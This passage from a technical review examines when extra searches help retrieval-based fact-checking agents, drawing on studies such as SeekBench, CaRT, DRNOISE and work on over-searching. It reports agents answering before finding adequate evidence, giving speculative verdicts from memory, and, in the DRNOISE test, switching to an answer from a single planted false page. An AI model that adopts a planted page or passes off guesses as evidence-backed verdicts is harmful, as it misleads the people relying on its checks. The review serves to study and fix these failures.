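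On the Wikipedia claims, however, missing evidence does not explain the fall. The system got 101 of the claims labelled "supported" or "refuted" right with both the small and the full stores. Nearly all of the loss was on the 65 claims labelled "not enough information", where correct verdicts dropped from 49 to 14. The system gave a decisive verdict on 48 of these.

The likely cause is near-miss evidence, meaning passages about a related claim. Of the 65 claims, 39 had nothing on their subject in the small store, and the system got only one of them wrong. The other 26 had sentences about a related claim, and the system got 15 wrong. The full Wikipedia has pages on all these subjects. Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether the passages supported the new verdicts, so a few of those verdicts may be right and the annotators' labels wrong. But if the labels are right, no passage in Wikipedia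 settles these claims, and further searching can only bring in more near misses.

On AVeriTeC, by contrast, the system lost verdicts on supported and refuted claims. For 60 of the 99 claims whose annotations cite web pages, at least one cited page was missing from the store. The store held every cited page for the other 39 claims, but a single search brought all of a claim's pages into the packet for only six of them. The gate and the ledger did no better, even though the store also held the pages that the first search missed for the remaining 33.

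Extra search rounds found little more evidence on Wikipedia either. A single search missed part of the reference evidence for 19 claims, and the ledger reduced that to 16. The tool agent's final packet held complete evidence for only 85 Wikipedia claims, compared with 109 for the single search, although the agent had come across complete evidence for 98 while searching.

### Four places to lose a verdict

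For claims with reference evidence, Pavlíček and colleagues sorted the errors by the first point where that evidence was incomplete. The last column of the table is an assessment of what another search could do.

| What happened to the evidence | Errors, small stores | Errors, full stores | Can another search help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was not in the store | 0 | 37 | Only in a different store |
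| It was in the store, but the search missed it | 0 | 28 | Yes, with a better query |
| The search found it, but it did not reach the packet | 2 | 3 | Seldom, since the fault is in selection |
| It was in the packet, but the verdict was wrong | 56 | 20 | Seldom, since the fault is in judgement |

Six more errors were technical failures, four with the small stores and two with the full ones.

A further search can even cause the third kind of error. The system chooses the packet again whenever it retrieves new passages, and a new passage can replace one needed to check the claim. For the Acme claim, a second search might bring in the passage on Alder, which could replace the one that names the founder.

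The 28 errors in the second row are the natural target for a search controller. If extra searches found all the missing evidence for these cases and the model then gave the right verdict every time, overall accuracy with the full stores would rise from 51.5% to 61.1%. Accuracy with the small stores was 73.4%, so even this ideal controller would recover less than half of the accuracy lost with the full stores.

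These counts show where evidence was missing, but the gaps may not have caused the errors, since another passage may have been just as good as the one the annotators chose. For AVeriTeC in the full stores, "in the packet" means only that the packet contained some passage from each cited page, possibly the wrong one. Some of the 20 errors in the last row could therefore also be search failures.

### What a few hundred claims can rule out

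Pavlíček and colleagues reran the full-store comparison after noticing that the model often gave different verdicts on identical input. In the first run, their server kept reloading the model. In the rerun, a single loaded copy handled every call, and verdicts on identical input rarely differed. The table shows each controller's accuracy minus that of the single pass, in percentage points.

| Controller | Run | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC |
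|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive gate | First | +3.0 | −1.1 | −2.0 |
| | Later | +1.0 | +4.3 | +1.0 |
| Question ledger | First | +1.0 | 0.0 | +1.0 |
| | Later | 0.0 | −2.2 | +4.0 |
| Tool agent | First | +4.0 | −5.4 | +6.0 |
| | Later | +6.0 | −3.2 | +7.0 |

The gate's gain of one to four points in the later run is the most consistent sign that extra rounds help. It corrected seven verdicts and spoiled one. If it really made no difference, each of those eight changes would be as likely to go one way as the other, and the chance of a split at least this uneven would be

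2 × (1 + 8) / 2⁸ ≈ 7%

So the gain may be real, but the evidence for it is weak. It is also small next to the 17 to 29 points lost with the full stores, and it took more than twice as many model calls.

The same arithmetic limits what we can conclude from the negative results. If two systems differ on ten of 100 claims, one must be right on at least nine of them, a net gain of eight points, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A controller that improved accuracy by three or four points would usually go undetected in a sample of this size. The tool agent's later run on AVeriTeC is compatible with anything from a 3-point loss to a 17-point gain.

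The Wikipedia result for the agent is firmer because Pavlíček and colleagues repeated that comparison on 714 previously unused claims. The agent was right on 54.2% of them and the single pass on 55.7%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −5.2 to +2.1 points, so this agent, which makes nearly nine model calls per claim, is unlikely to gain more than about two points. They did not include the gate or the ledger in the repeat, and they had no second sample for AVeriTeC, where the agent looked most promising.

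### Searching only when unsure

A system can also save searches without losing accuracy. In *FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024), a model reads a claim and either gives a verdict or writes a search query. It starts with no evidence, so it can answer immediately from memory. If it searches, it makes the same choice again with the results added, up to a fixed limit.

The FIRE paper compares its system with SAFE, an earlier one that runs a set number of searches for every claim. When GPT-4o mini checked 559 claims, SAFE's searches cost $2.93 and FIRE's cost $0.20. At about a tenth of a cent per search, that is roughly five searches per claim for SAFE and one for every three claims for FIRE. FIRE scored somewhat better than SAFE on two of the three test sets and worse on the other.

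In a preliminary test on 631 other claims, Xie and colleagues forced the model to search at least once or at least twice. Search costs roughly doubled, from $0.44 to $0.83 with one required search and $0.87 with two. The F1 score for spotting false claims stayed at 0.67 with one required search and fell to 0.64 with two. They suggest that most of the claims were easy and that the extra results added noise.

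But the model can skip searches largely because it relies on memory. When Xie and colleagues turned search off, GPT-4o became clearly worse at spotting false claims on one test set (0.57, against 0.68 with search) and slightly better on the other two. Verdicts given without any passages are speculative. The study scored only whether verdicts were right, and it left out claims whose original label was "not supported". The results therefore show that many searches are unnecessary for accuracy, but not that readers can do without the evidence.

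Their review of 135 errors fits the pattern in the full stores. Thirty involved missing or inaccurate outside evidence, and 16 came from false beliefs the model had learned in training. More or better searching might have fixed some of those 46. The rest included doubtful labels, unclear claims, faulty reasoning and matters of opinion. In one case, the model rejected a claim about "FUN Word-Cross Puzzle" because the game appeared in the evidence as "Word-Cross Puzzle".

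### Political claims and Wikipedia claims

Whether searching helps at all depends on the claims. *Web Retrieval Agents for Evidence-Based Misinformation Detection* (Tian, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested a system in which a model without internet access wrote queries for a second model that searched the web. The tests used political claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact and claims from FEVER 2.0. The scores are macro F1, which gives true and false claims equal weight.

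| Model | Claims | No search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (January 2024) | PolitiFact | 58.9% | 71.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | PolitiFact | 64.1% | 71.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | PolitiFact | 59.3% | 64.7% |
| GPT-4 (January 2024) | FEVER 2.0 | 84.7% | 84.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | FEVER 2.0 | 75.9% | 71.0% |

GPT-4 was already right on most of the FEVER 2.0 claims without looking anything up, probably because it had learned Wikipedia in training. A better search can hardly raise accuracy on such claims, although it can give readers evidence to check.

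On the political claims, results depended on where the model searched. GPT-3.5 scored 60.3% when it searched the web with PolitiFact blocked, but only about 50% when it searched Wikipedia, which was worse than not searching at all. Wikipedia often lacks the evidence needed to check a viral political claim.

Searching also hurt results on some claims that left out necessary context, especially the place. Many PolitiFact claims assume a reader in the United States, and Tian and colleagues suspect that the searches returned facts about other places. The study compared searching with not searching, and the models made only 1.1 to 1.7 searches per claim on average, so the gains on political claims do not show that a third or fourth search is useful.

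A much larger study of PolitiFact claims also found that access to the right document matters most. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims. The models had to give each claim one of PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or abstain.

Built-in web search raised GPT-4o's macro F1 by 0.50 and GPT-4o mini's by 0.35. These are large gains, though DeVerna and colleagues describe the gains from web search as moderate overall. The two models linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim in 44% to 46% of their answers, so they had often found the published verdict. Google's Gemini 2.0 models did worse with search than without it and almost never cited a page.

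DeVerna and colleagues then gave the models summaries of PolitiFact articles from a database they had built. The best score rose from 0.27 without the summaries to 0.90 with them, according to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. Even the GPT models that already had web search gained 0.16 and 0.24 from the summaries.

Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so a model that received the right summary had only to copy the rating. The test shows that models can use a fact-check once they have it, but it gives little evidence that better sources would help with claims nobody has checked yet. The right summary was among the first three in 96% of cases, and giving the models six or nine summaries made little difference, which repeats a result from the small stores.

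### Where more searches do help

Repeated searching is more likely to help with questions that need several facts. McCleary and Ghawaly (2026), in *Quantifying the Accuracy and Cost Impact of Design Decisions*, tested six models with limits of one, two and three searches, and with no limit. They conclude that accuracy levels off after about three searches, but their results averaged over the six models are more mixed.

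| Question set | One search | Two | Three | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 68% | 72% | 77% |
| HotpotQA | 56% | 71% | 75% | 75% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 17% | 25% | 28% | 34% |

With more searches, accuracy levels off on HotpotQA but keeps rising on the other two datasets. On HotpotQA, removing the three-search limit raised the accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini from 86.7% to 92.9% but lowered Qwen 3 14B's from 69.4% to 64.5%. McCleary and Ghawaly tested question answering, not fact-checking. In fact-checking, many claims already name the people and things they are about, which gives the first search a better chance of finding the evidence.

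This supports the view that extra searches could help more than the negative results suggest. Pavlíček and colleagues used a small model, allowed it only a few searches, and took two-thirds of their claims from sets based on Wikipedia. With the small stores, about half of their tool agent's Wikipedia investigations ended because it repeated an earlier action. A stronger agent might write better queries and keep the right passages, and harder claims would give it more to find.

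The best evidence for that reply comes from Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* They collected 718 claims from five expert databases. One kind of claim is that a certain object is a planet orbiting a certain star. The databases record what experts have concluded from the whole literature, so one paper may not be enough to verify a claim. For three of the five databases, Ai and colleagues also removed claims that a model could judge correctly from memory.

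Their system, ProClaim, searches for papers, extracts relevant facts and stores each with its source and a note of whether it supports or refutes the claim. It uses these notes to choose the next search, and a separate sufficiency judge helps decide when to stop. The table compares ProClaim with other set-ups that used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. ReAct is a simpler agent that searches repeatedly but keeps everything it reads in one growing text. Claude Code is a general-purpose agent. The figures are the share of claims on which each set-up agreed with the experts.

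| Subject of the claims | No search | Five abstracts from one search | ReAct | Claude Code | ProClaim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein interactions | 63% | 66% | 78% | 83% | 80% |
| Signals between cells | 53% | 48% | 70% | 74% | 78% |
| Gene regulation | 21% | 60% | 74% | 82% | 72% |
| Atomic nuclei | 5% | 13% | 18% | 22% | 52% |
| Planets | 7% | 36% | 55% | 55% | 66% |

All three agents did better than a single search on every subject, often by more than ten points. These gains are much larger than those of any controller tested by Pavlíček and colleagues. On two of the biological subjects, a single search had added little or nothing. Ai and colleagues also found that models with one search labelled too many claims as refuted, treating a lack of support as evidence against the claim.

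The gains do not all come from searching again, because the agents could also read more than five abstracts and, for the biological claims, use a second database. The form of the evidence mattered too. On a sample of 200 claims, Ai and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the papers ProClaim had found, in different forms. The model agreed with the experts on 65% of claims when it read the abstracts, 70% with the full texts where available, and 77% with only the extracted facts. The papers were the same each time, so even this stronger model made some errors that could be fixed without another search.

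More rounds did not always help. When Ai and colleagues told the agent to use all four permitted rounds, agreement on the same 200 claims was 65%. When a trained judge helped the agent decide when to stop, agreement reached 77% in slightly fewer rounds.

The strongest search agents in these studies used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and none of the studies tested the leading models of late 2026. Ai and colleagues did not compare one, two and three searches with everything else held fixed, or check whether the retrieved papers supported each verdict. Based on their results, capable agents probably gain from further searches on difficult claims, but the results don't show how much of the gain comes from the searches themselves.

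## When do search agents stop too early, too late or on misleading evidence?

Search agents, which choose their own queries, must also decide when they have enough evidence, and they don't learn to do this just from having access to search. They often answer before they have found good evidence. They may also keep querying a source that has stopped helping, or accept the first page that states an answer. In some of these cases the agent judges the evidence correctly but does not act on its judgement, so judging more accurately whether the evidence is sufficient would solve only part of the problem.

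### Answering before the evidence is good

Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, introduce SeekBench, a benchmark that examines search agents step by step. Experts labelled the steps in 190 runs, and GPT-4.1-mini then applied the same labels to 28,493 runs on seven sets of questions. For each search, *C* is 1 if the result is clear and 0 if it is vague or mixes up several subjects. *Q* is 1 if the result contains enough information and 0 otherwise. The evidence state is

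*E* = *C* + *Q*

so 0 means poor evidence, 1 partial and 2 good.

An ideal agent answers if the state is good and searches again if it is not. Let *π*\*(*k*) be 1 when *k* = 2 and 0 otherwise. The calibration error of a run is

CE = Σₖ *P*(*E* = *k*) × |*P*(answer | *E* = *k*) − *π*\*(*k*)|

For each state, this measure takes the gap between how often the agent answered and how often it should have, and weights it by how common the state was. Suppose an agent gets a poor result, searches again, gets a partial result and answers. One of its two decisions was wrong, so its error is 0.5. An agent that gets a good result, searches again anyway, gets another good result and answers also has an error of 0.5. Because the measure does not distinguish stopping too early from stopping too late, Shao and colleagues also report the two failures separately.

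| Agent | Answered without ever reaching good evidence | Reached good evidence but gave no answer | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.1% | 3.0% | 0.329 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with examples in the prompt | 51.1% | 2.4% | 0.317 |
| DeepResearcher | 46.1% | 4.8% | 0.309 |
| ReSearch | 40.6% | 4.7% | 0.305 |
| ASearcher | 34.3% | 4.4% | 0.302 |
| Search-R1 | 22.6% | 18.7% | 0.319 |

The last four agents, which learned to search through reinforcement learning, together answered too early in 35.3% of runs, well below the rate for the untrained model. This is compatible with the EchoSpec result, in which similar training made a model abstain less. A trained agent can search for longer before it answers and still guess when the store lacks the passage it needs.

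A later paper quotes a rate of 76.5% for the trained agents. The figure comes from SeekBench's appendix, which gives it as the share of runs in which the agent answered before it had good evidence. But it can't be the average of the four agents' rates, which range from 22.6% to 46.1%. It may refer to a different set of runs, such as only those that ended in an answer, but SeekBench does not explain it. The 35.3% figure is safer because it is consistent with the individual agents' results.

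That figure depends on a loose definition of good evidence. The labelling prompt includes the latest query and its results, but not the original question. In the Acme example, "Mira was born in Alder" counts as good evidence for the query "Where was Mira born?", even though the claim about France is still unresolved. The true rate of early answers on multi-hop questions may therefore be higher, although it could be lower where several partial results together settle the question. When the trained agents answered with good evidence, only 31.6% of their answers were right, compared with 8.4% when they answered with poor evidence.

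More recent agents also stop early, at least on a different kind of task. In *DOGBENCH*, Liu, Silva and colleagues (2026) asked agents, including ones built on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, to update software documentation after a code change. In 33.1% of 1,267 submissions, the agent stopped before finding the decisive evidence and relied on a plausible assumption instead.

### Stopping because the conversation is long

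Training an agent on examples of when to stop can teach it the wrong signal. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *CaRT* using simulated conversations between a doctor and a patient. After each question and answer, a small Qwen model decided whether to stop, and another model then gave a diagnosis.

The original Qwen model rarely stopped at any point. After ordinary fine-tuning, it became more likely to stop as the conversation went on, regardless of what the patient had said. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with only three conversations. Longer conversations usually contain more information, so length predicts the right label in most training examples, and a model can learn to rely on length instead of content.

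To fix this, they train the model on pairs of conversations that differ only in the last question and answer. In one, the last answer raises the chance of a correct diagnosis by at least 50 percentage points, and the model should stop; in the other, it leaves that chance below 30%, and the model should continue. Both have the same number of turns, so the model can't use length to decide. REAL, which trains a model on each claim with and without its evidence, relies on the same idea.

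After this training, the model's probability of stopping rose sharply at the answers that made a diagnosis possible. It correctly classified 84.9% of conversations from new pairs, compared with 56.7% for the original model. Adding written explanations to the training data lowered accuracy to 66.3%, though Liu and colleagues argue from a further test that explanations help the model generalise. On skin conditions, which were unlike the training cases, the full method still did better than asking a fixed number of questions, while the original and ordinarily fine-tuned models did worse.

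The study covered diagnosis and mathematics, not document search. It counted information as sufficient when another model could name the right diagnosis, but that model may have relied partly on memory. For fact-checking, the pairs would need labels based on whether the packet settles the claim.

### Searching on after a source has failed

A better query may still succeed after a source returns one useless result, but five in a row are much stronger evidence that the source has failed. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, published in October 2026, reports whether agents act on such evidence.

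The researchers used HotpotQA questions, each with its own store of ten paragraphs, and allowed the agent eight actions, including its answer. To make the source fail, they replaced a search result with a paragraph from another question's store. They compared a source that always worked, one that always failed, three that recovered after one, two or three failures, and one that failed from the third result on. After each result, they asked the model whether the result was useful or useless, using a copy of the conversation so that asking could not affect the search.

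The agents called a failing source's results useless 97–100% of the time. Most also recognized useful results, calling a paragraph with a supporting fact useful in 77–98% of cases when it first came up. Yet after judging five results in a row useless, five of the seven agents stopped to answer on at most 7% of questions. Qwen3-8B did so on one question in 292. Otherwise, they usually searched until they ran out of actions.

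The other two agents did somewhat better. Search-R1 answered 18% of such questions, but it judged most results from a working source useless, so its judgements mean little. Claude Sonnet 5 stopped on its own more often, but used up its actions on 29 of 65 comparable questions.

The agents might have kept searching because they predicted that the next search would succeed. The researchers therefore asked three of the smaller models to estimate their chances of success if they kept searching and if they answered immediately. Llama 3.1 8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its estimates favoured answering.

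### Comparing agents at the same step

An agent that answers after five useless results may be reacting to them, or it may answer at about the sixth step whatever it finds. If the source fails from the start, every step adds a useless result, so the agent would behave the same way under either explanation.

The researchers separated them by comparing histories in which the agent has judged every result useless with histories of the same length in which it has judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful. Δ is the probability of answering in the first case minus the probability in the second. For example, if an agent with five results answers in 30% of the first kind of history and 10% of the second, Δ is 20 percentage points, which suggests that a run of useless results makes the agent more likely to answer. An agent that always answers at the sixth step has a Δ of zero.

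The table gives Δ in percentage points for four models, first with the basic prompt and then with one change at a time.

| Change | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −11 | −2 | −6 | −7 |
| Permission to answer from memory | −16 | −19 | −32 | +1 |
| Limit on actions stated | −18 | −10 | −20 | 0 |
| Limit and a price for each search stated | −18 | −17 | −19 | +9 |
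| Stopping rule stated in words | −31 | +9 | −18 | +8 |
| Running count of useless results shown | −24 | −14 | −15 | Not tested |
| Stopping rule enforced by software | +33 | +37 | +33 | +33 |

An agent that has found something useful may have good reason to answer, so a negative value is not always a fault. In a separate analysis that allowed for this, each further useless result lowered the probability of answering by 1 to 2 points for the three smaller models with the basic prompt, when it should have raised it.

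The prompts affected when agents stopped. When allowed to answer from memory, Qwen3 8B often answered early, even when the source would soon have recovered. The smaller models, when told the limit on actions, responded to it rather than to the evidence. They mostly answered with their last permitted action, and raising the limit from eight to sixteen moved their typical answer from the eighth action to the sixteenth without improving accuracy. Telling models to "stop after five useless results" had only part of the intended effect on two models and none of it on the other two.

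### What the enforced rule achieves

The enforced rule takes the decision away from the model: after five consecutive "useless" judgements, the software around the model removes the search tool and prompts it to answer. The positive values in the last row of the table follow from this design, so the accuracy figures are more informative. Averaged over the six kinds of source, accuracy rose by 2.6 to 9.7 points for the four models in the table and Claude Haiku 4.5. The stopping point stayed the same when the researchers doubled the limit.

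The threshold of five suited these sources, which recovered after at most three failures. When a source recovered only after five failures, the rule stopped the agent just before the source returned useful results. Accuracy on that source fell by 21 points for Qwen3 8B and 14 points for Qwen3 32B.

For RAG, the more serious objection is that the rule makes the agent answer even when every result so far has been useless. The answer then has to come from memory or a guess, so it is speculative even when it is right. The rule raised accuracy more on FEVER claims, where random guesses are right half the time. The smaller models gained 13 to 20 points there.

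The scoring encouraged this because it neither rewarded abstaining nor penalized errors. When forced to answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 114 of 284 questions right (40%). If each wrong answer had lost one point, abstaining on all 284 would have scored better. A fact-checking system could keep the same trigger but make the agent abstain or try another source.

The researchers also tested a second, slower search tool with an intact copy of the store. Qwen3 8B and 32B switched to it after the first useless result. Llama 3.1 8B had switched in only 17% of questions by its fourth action, and its accuracy was 5%, compared with 50% when the main tool worked. Disabling the failed tool after five useless results raised Llama's average accuracy by about 5 points. Unlike forcing an answer from memory, this can give the model real evidence.

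Unrelated paragraphs are easy to dismiss, but real searches more often return near misses. When tested on pages about the right subject with the supporting facts removed, the models judged 76–97% of them useless. After five such judgements, the agents still answered on only 5–21% of questions. The models were therefore worse at recognising near misses as useless than unrelated paragraphs, and the agents still usually failed to act on those judgements.

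### More searching, less abstention

Some questions have no answer that a search could find. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable ones were about unknown facts such as future events, contained a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or left out necessary information ("What is the capital of Georgia?").

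With search, the models' average accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of unanswerable questions on which they correctly abstained fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Most of that fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. Across the other eight, abstention fell by about 2.5 points on average, and Kimi K2 abstained slightly more often with search. For most models, the harm was small compared with the gain on answerable questions.

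Xie and colleagues raised o4-mini's search limit from 0 to 19. Its accuracy on answerable questions stopped rising at a limit of about seven, but as the limit increased further, it continued to abstain less often on unanswerable ones.

Search results may contribute to this because documents mostly record what people know and seldom state that something is unknown. The researchers sorted the unanswerable questions by what the search had returned. When all the relevant passages seemed to support an answer, six models abstained correctly only 16–20% of the time. When all of them indicated that the question could not be answered, the models did so 89–99% of the time. The questions in these groups may also have differed in difficulty, so the passages may not explain the whole gap.

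Adding ten artificial documents per question indicating that it had no answer raised abstention by only 3.6 points, perhaps because the search often ranked them too low. Including examples of proper abstention in the prompt worked better, raising abstention from 50.2% to 63.4% while reducing accuracy on answerable questions by less than two points. However, the questions that called for abstention were unanswerable in themselves, which is different from an answerable question with incomplete retrieved evidence.

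### A page that states the wrong answer

An agent can also stop because a false page appears to settle the question. *DRNOISE* tests this with 100 questions, each in two versions. One question is which supplier held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No document names the supplier, but the agent can work it out from certificates and delivery records. Two separate sets of records lead to the same answer, Brindle Components.

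The second version keeps all these records and adds one ordinary-looking article that names another supplier, Orison Fabrication. Any fall in accuracy is therefore due to the added article, not to missing evidence in the store.

| Model | Right without the false page | Right with the false page | Right answers that changed to the false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
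| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |

GPT-5.4 averaged 4.5 searches when the false page was present, down from 7.1. It found at least one true record for every question, but a complete set for only 16 of the 100, down from 45. When the researchers put all the records in its input, along with the false page, it answered 91 questions correctly. The model could usually resolve the conflict when it had all the records, but it had often stopped searching before it found them.

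A simple case from the paper's mathematical model shows how this happens. Suppose an agent needs *m* further searches to refute the false page and stops with probability *s* before each one. It gives the false answer with probability

1 − (1 − *s*)ᵐ

An agent with a 20% chance of stopping before each of four searches has a 59% chance of stopping before it completes them all. This calculation assumes that the agent always drops a claim it has refuted, so every error comes from stopping early. Raising the search limit would not help, because the agent stops before reaching it.

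Real agents sometimes give a false answer after their searches have returned records that refute it, as happened in two of the runs the researchers read closely.

With the false page present, a general instruction to check the evidence raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 12% to 28% in a single run. An instruction to check any answer in a summary against the underlying records raised it to 67%, but the prompt's writer already knew what form the false page would take. Of the questions GPT-5.4 had answered correctly without the false page, it switched to the false answer on 84% when the page appeared to be a trade review and on 54% when it appeared to be an anonymous forum post.

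A sufficiency judge alone doesn't prevent this error, because the false page supplies a definite answer, as the outdated page on food allergens did. If the packet also contains records that contradict the page, a careful judge can notice the conflict and call the evidence insufficient. But a few true records may not contradict the page until the agent has found the others. For example, a delivery log that shows one punctual shipment is compatible with either supplier. A judge would have little reason to reject the packet at that point, and approving it would end the search too soon.

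### Conflicting sources of unequal credibility

A system that finds conflicting sources still has to decide which to trust. In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 611 claims for which GPT-4 found web pages both for and against. Human annotators confirmed the conflict for 287. One claim was that Paul Pogba had retired from international football over remarks by President Macron. Iran's Mehr News Agency reported it as news, while the BBC reported that Pogba was taking legal action over the story.

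Ge and colleagues gave three open models information about each source's record, mainly from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets. They tried removing documents from unreliable sources, ranking credible sources higher, and putting a description of each source next to its passage. The descriptions worked best. A single credibility score discards detail, and removing unreliable documents can also remove the context needed to recognise a false story.

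The improvement over the best method without source information was small. On the 611 claims, the best macro F1 score rose from 68.5% to 69.3% for Llama 3.1, from 69.5% to 70.5% for Qwen 2 and from 71.5% to 73.9% for Mistral. Accuracy is less useful here because 80% of the claims were false, so a system that always answered "no" would have been about as accurate as the best method. Using ten passages instead of five did not help.

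Four researchers who checked a sample of the claims also found the task hard. They were right about half the time, with or without source descriptions, and often answered "unsure". The models could answer only yes or no, so the study does not show whether they would abstain when the sources were inconclusive.

### Remedies for the judgement and for the decision to stop

Some remedies improve the agent's judgement of its evidence, and others change what it does with that judgement.

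| Remedy | What it acts on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency judge | Judgement | Can accept a false page that gives a definite answer |
| Descriptions of sources | Judgement | Needs reliable ratings, and the gains so far are small |
| Instruction to check summaries against records | Both | Has to anticipate what the false page looks like |
| Paired training, as in CaRT | Both | Not yet tested on document search |
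| Examples of abstention in the prompt | Decision | Loses a few right answers |
| Enforced stopping rule | Decision | Depends on the judgement and on a suitable threshold |

A developer can find out which kind of fix an agent needs by recording its judgement separately from its actions, as the researchers did with copied conversations. If the agent rates near-miss passages as sufficient, its judgement needs improving. If it rates them as useless but answers or keeps searching anyway, software that enforces the decision is likely to help more than another prompt instruction.

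Enforcing the decision can cause harm if the judgement is wrong. Software that ends every search once a judge approves the packet would stop an agent at the article on Orison Fabrication, before it reached the delivery records. A rule that waits for five useless results would not help either, because the agent would probably judge the article useful.
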